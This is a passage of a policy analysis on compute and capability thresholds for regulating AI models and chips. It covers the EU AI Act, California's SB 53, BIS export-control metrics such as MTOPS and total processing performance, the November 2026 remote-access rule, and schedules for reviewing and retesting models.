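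These duties under the Act have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A vague rebuttal and a rough compute count are tolerable under the Act because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still sell it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept compute estimates with a margin of error of 30 percent. If a developer estimates 8 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25. The developer can notify the Commission as a precaution and proceed with its launch. Under an export control, the same uncertainty could delay a contract or expose the company to a penalty.

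The formula for choosing a cutoff, N / (N + M), gives the same answer. In the illustration, 27 percent of the models above the compute line are dangerous, and 3 percent of those below it. If a needless license does a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, requiring a license is worthwhile when the chance that a model is dangerous is above 9 percent, so the requirement would cover only the models above the line. If a needless duty to report does a hundredth as much harm as reporting can prevent, the duty is worthwhile above 1 percent and could reasonably cover all 100 models.

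The Act requires much more than paperwork, so it does burden a harmless developer, but the Commission can later correct a mistaken designation with limited harm. If a government wrongly refuses an export, though, the developer may permanently lose a customer, and if it wrongly allows one, it cannot get the weights back.

California's SB 53 is simpler. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The law gives developers no way to rebut their coverage, and it has no way to add a dangerous model that used less compute. Those limits are tolerable in a disclosure law, but the revenue test would be a poor fit for export controls because a startup's weights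 can be as dangerous as a large company's.

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed covered a model above 10^26 operations only if that compute cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar limit exempts models trained with more compute, which is the wrong direction for an export control. At Heim's assumed price, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million. A 20 percent fall in that price would have taken a model trained with that much compute out of the bill without making it less capable.

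### Why chips keep a compute measure

Under any of these designs, BIS would still have reason to measure chips by their computing power. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, but computing power is what a chip's buyer is paying for, and the seller can measure it before there is any model to test. Even if BIS controlled models purely by capability, it would still need hardware limits like the current ones.

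BIS measures a chip's total processing performance roughly by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800. Chips do fewer operations a second on longer numbers, so if the score didn't include bit length, a seller could lower it by quoting the speed for longer numbers.

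Hardware limits can also be graded. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed how it reviews applications to send certain chips to China and Macau. Chips with a score under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200, still needed a license, but if the applicant met certain conditions, the bureau would decide case by case instead of presuming denial. Regulators could use a capability score the same way for models, automatically refusing applications above a set score and deciding individually on those below it.

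The November 2026 rule on remote computing is also a hardware control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

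About 750 H100s, the limit for "significant" remote computing, perform roughly 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40 percent of their top speed. That is enough to train a model close to the EU's line, but reaching 10^26 would take nearly 11 years. The limit would look low if BIS only wanted to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models, but it also wants to stop them from running advanced models for purposes such as cyber-espionage. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

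The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. The preamble is less clear about two separate Chinese customers that each rent 400, because BIS writes of "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry use the comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027, to comment on both the threshold and how BIS adds up the chips.

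A license requirement can also arise long after the sale. If a data center operator buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a license, even if it bought the chips secondhand. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which it considers less of a threat, but the same chips can also train language models. A company could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night, and BIS is relying on data centers to investigate their customers. The exemption is also disputable on its merits, because BIS names "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and a social media recommender decides which posts people see.

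BIS now requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. But Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS thus relies on reporting, the lighter requirement, for the companies it trusts more.

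### What happened to the computer-performance limits

The United States has long used numerical limits to control computer exports. From the early 1990s it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 a computer counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. By 1996 the limits depended on the destination. For a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia, sellers could ship computers rated up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers without a license.

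Ordinary computers soon caught up with the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop with pictures of tanks because the machine was fast enough to fall under the export controls. A 1997 law had made the limits slow to change. The president had to tell Congress and then wait 180 days before raising the performance level above which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

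The government raised the limit for the same group of countries again and again, then replaced the measure:

| Year | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS, for civilian buyers |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| Early 2020s | 70 weighted teraflops |

From 1996 to 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. By then the measure had become less useful, because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into one powerful cluster and because MTOPS was a poor guide to how well newer designs handled demanding scientific work. The government's own auditors had called MTOPS outdated in 2000.

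In 2006 BIS switched to adjusted peak performance, which it calculates as

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × speed),

where speed is the number of 64-bit calculations per second in trillions. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for other types. A machine with 1,000 ordinary processors, each doing 2 billion calculations a second, scored 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and was under the limit. With vector processors of the same speed, it scored 1.8 and was over it. BIS had noticed that equal raw speed did not mean equal usefulness, and it corrected for this without having to test each machine on a weapons problem. The idea could carry over to a compute filter for models, with a higher weight for operations spent on reinforcement learning in hacking, for example.

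The new measure also became outdated. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training mostly uses much shorter ones, and an H100 is roughly 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones. A chip's 64-bit speed is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is for AI, and BIS wrote separate limits for AI chips in 2022.

BIS changed the limit in its computer controls far more often than the unit it was measured in. A drafter can plan for this by putting the unit in the main text of an entry and the limit in an annex that BIS can replace quickly. The computer limits only ever needed to go up, but for AI models, a compute filter needs to come down as algorithms improve, and a capability threshold needs to go up as open-weight models improve.

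### Review dates and triggers

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which all the agencies reported that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. The agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to follow. An instruction to review rules "as needed" is therefore weak. SB 53 does better by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

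A federal entry for AI models could combine fixed dates with events that bring a review forward:

| Part of the entry | Regular review | Event that triggers an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | Every six months | A model under the filter passes the capability test |
| Test tasks | Every six months | The best models complete more than 90 percent |
| Passing score | Every year | An open-weight model reaches it |
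| Testing budget | Every year | The price of tokens halves |
| The whole entry | Expires after a year unless BIS renews it | The test stops matching the attacks that people actually carry out |

The expiry date, which BIS's temporary 0Y521 entries also have, forces officials to defend the entry every year. But a control could lapse because an office was busy. BIS should have to publish its decision a month before the date, so that any lapse is deliberate.

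An automatic cut to the compute filter, such as dividing the line by three every year to keep pace with better algorithms, could lower the line too fast. Heim argues that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the line should fall. If defenders learn to cope with a given ability, the government may no longer need to control it, and the line could stay put or even rise. An automatic cut would also soon cover a great many models, since a filter that started at 10^25 operations would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years.

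Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust wages for inflation. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the base year, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations counts as 1.2 × 10^26. Heim objects that the result depends on the performance measure, that outsiders can't check it without a company's private information, and that publishing it could show competitors how fast the company's methods are improving. These are good reasons to keep effective compute out of an exporter's calculation, but CAISI could still use a rough estimate when it proposes the next filter.

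Testing some models below the filter is the only direct way to find out whether it is too high. In the illustration, 2 of the 70 models below the filter were dangerous. If CAISI tested 20 of the 70 at random, it would have about a 45 percent chance of catching at least one of the two, and about a 70 percent chance over two such reviews. It would also flag around two harmless models each time, so it should retest with more tasks before treating a result as evidence against the filter. BIS would need the power to ask for these models, because their developers would otherwise have no contact with the licensing system.

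The hardware limits need review for the same reason. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two years later the 750 H100s in the remote-computing rule could do in one year what would have taken about 8.4 × 10^25 operations at the start.

### Retesting after upgrades

The amount of compute added to a model is a poor guide to when it needs another test. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule works for deciding who is responsible for a model, but using it to trigger retests would miss changes that take little compute, such as DeepSeek's imitation training. A short retest after every update would catch more of them, and a full test should follow if the score shifts by more than chance would explain.

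New tools can make every existing model more capable at once, and CAISI could not retest them all. It could keep a few open-weight models as a fixed reference and retest them whenever a promising tool appears. Suppose a reference model completes 9 of 40 tasks with the old tools and 13 with the new ones, and a larger set of tasks confirms the gain. The passing score is 12, so models that previously completed 8 to 11 might now reach it. CAISI would retest those models but not the ones that completed only 2.

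BIS can announce in advance that it will relax a threshold, but a stricter threshold has to take effect on the day it is published, because advance notice would give companies time to send their weights abroad. The November 2026 chip rule took effect on publication, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. An entry for models could work with a much shorter allowance or none, because a company can copy weights to another country in hours, while chips can spend weeks at sea.
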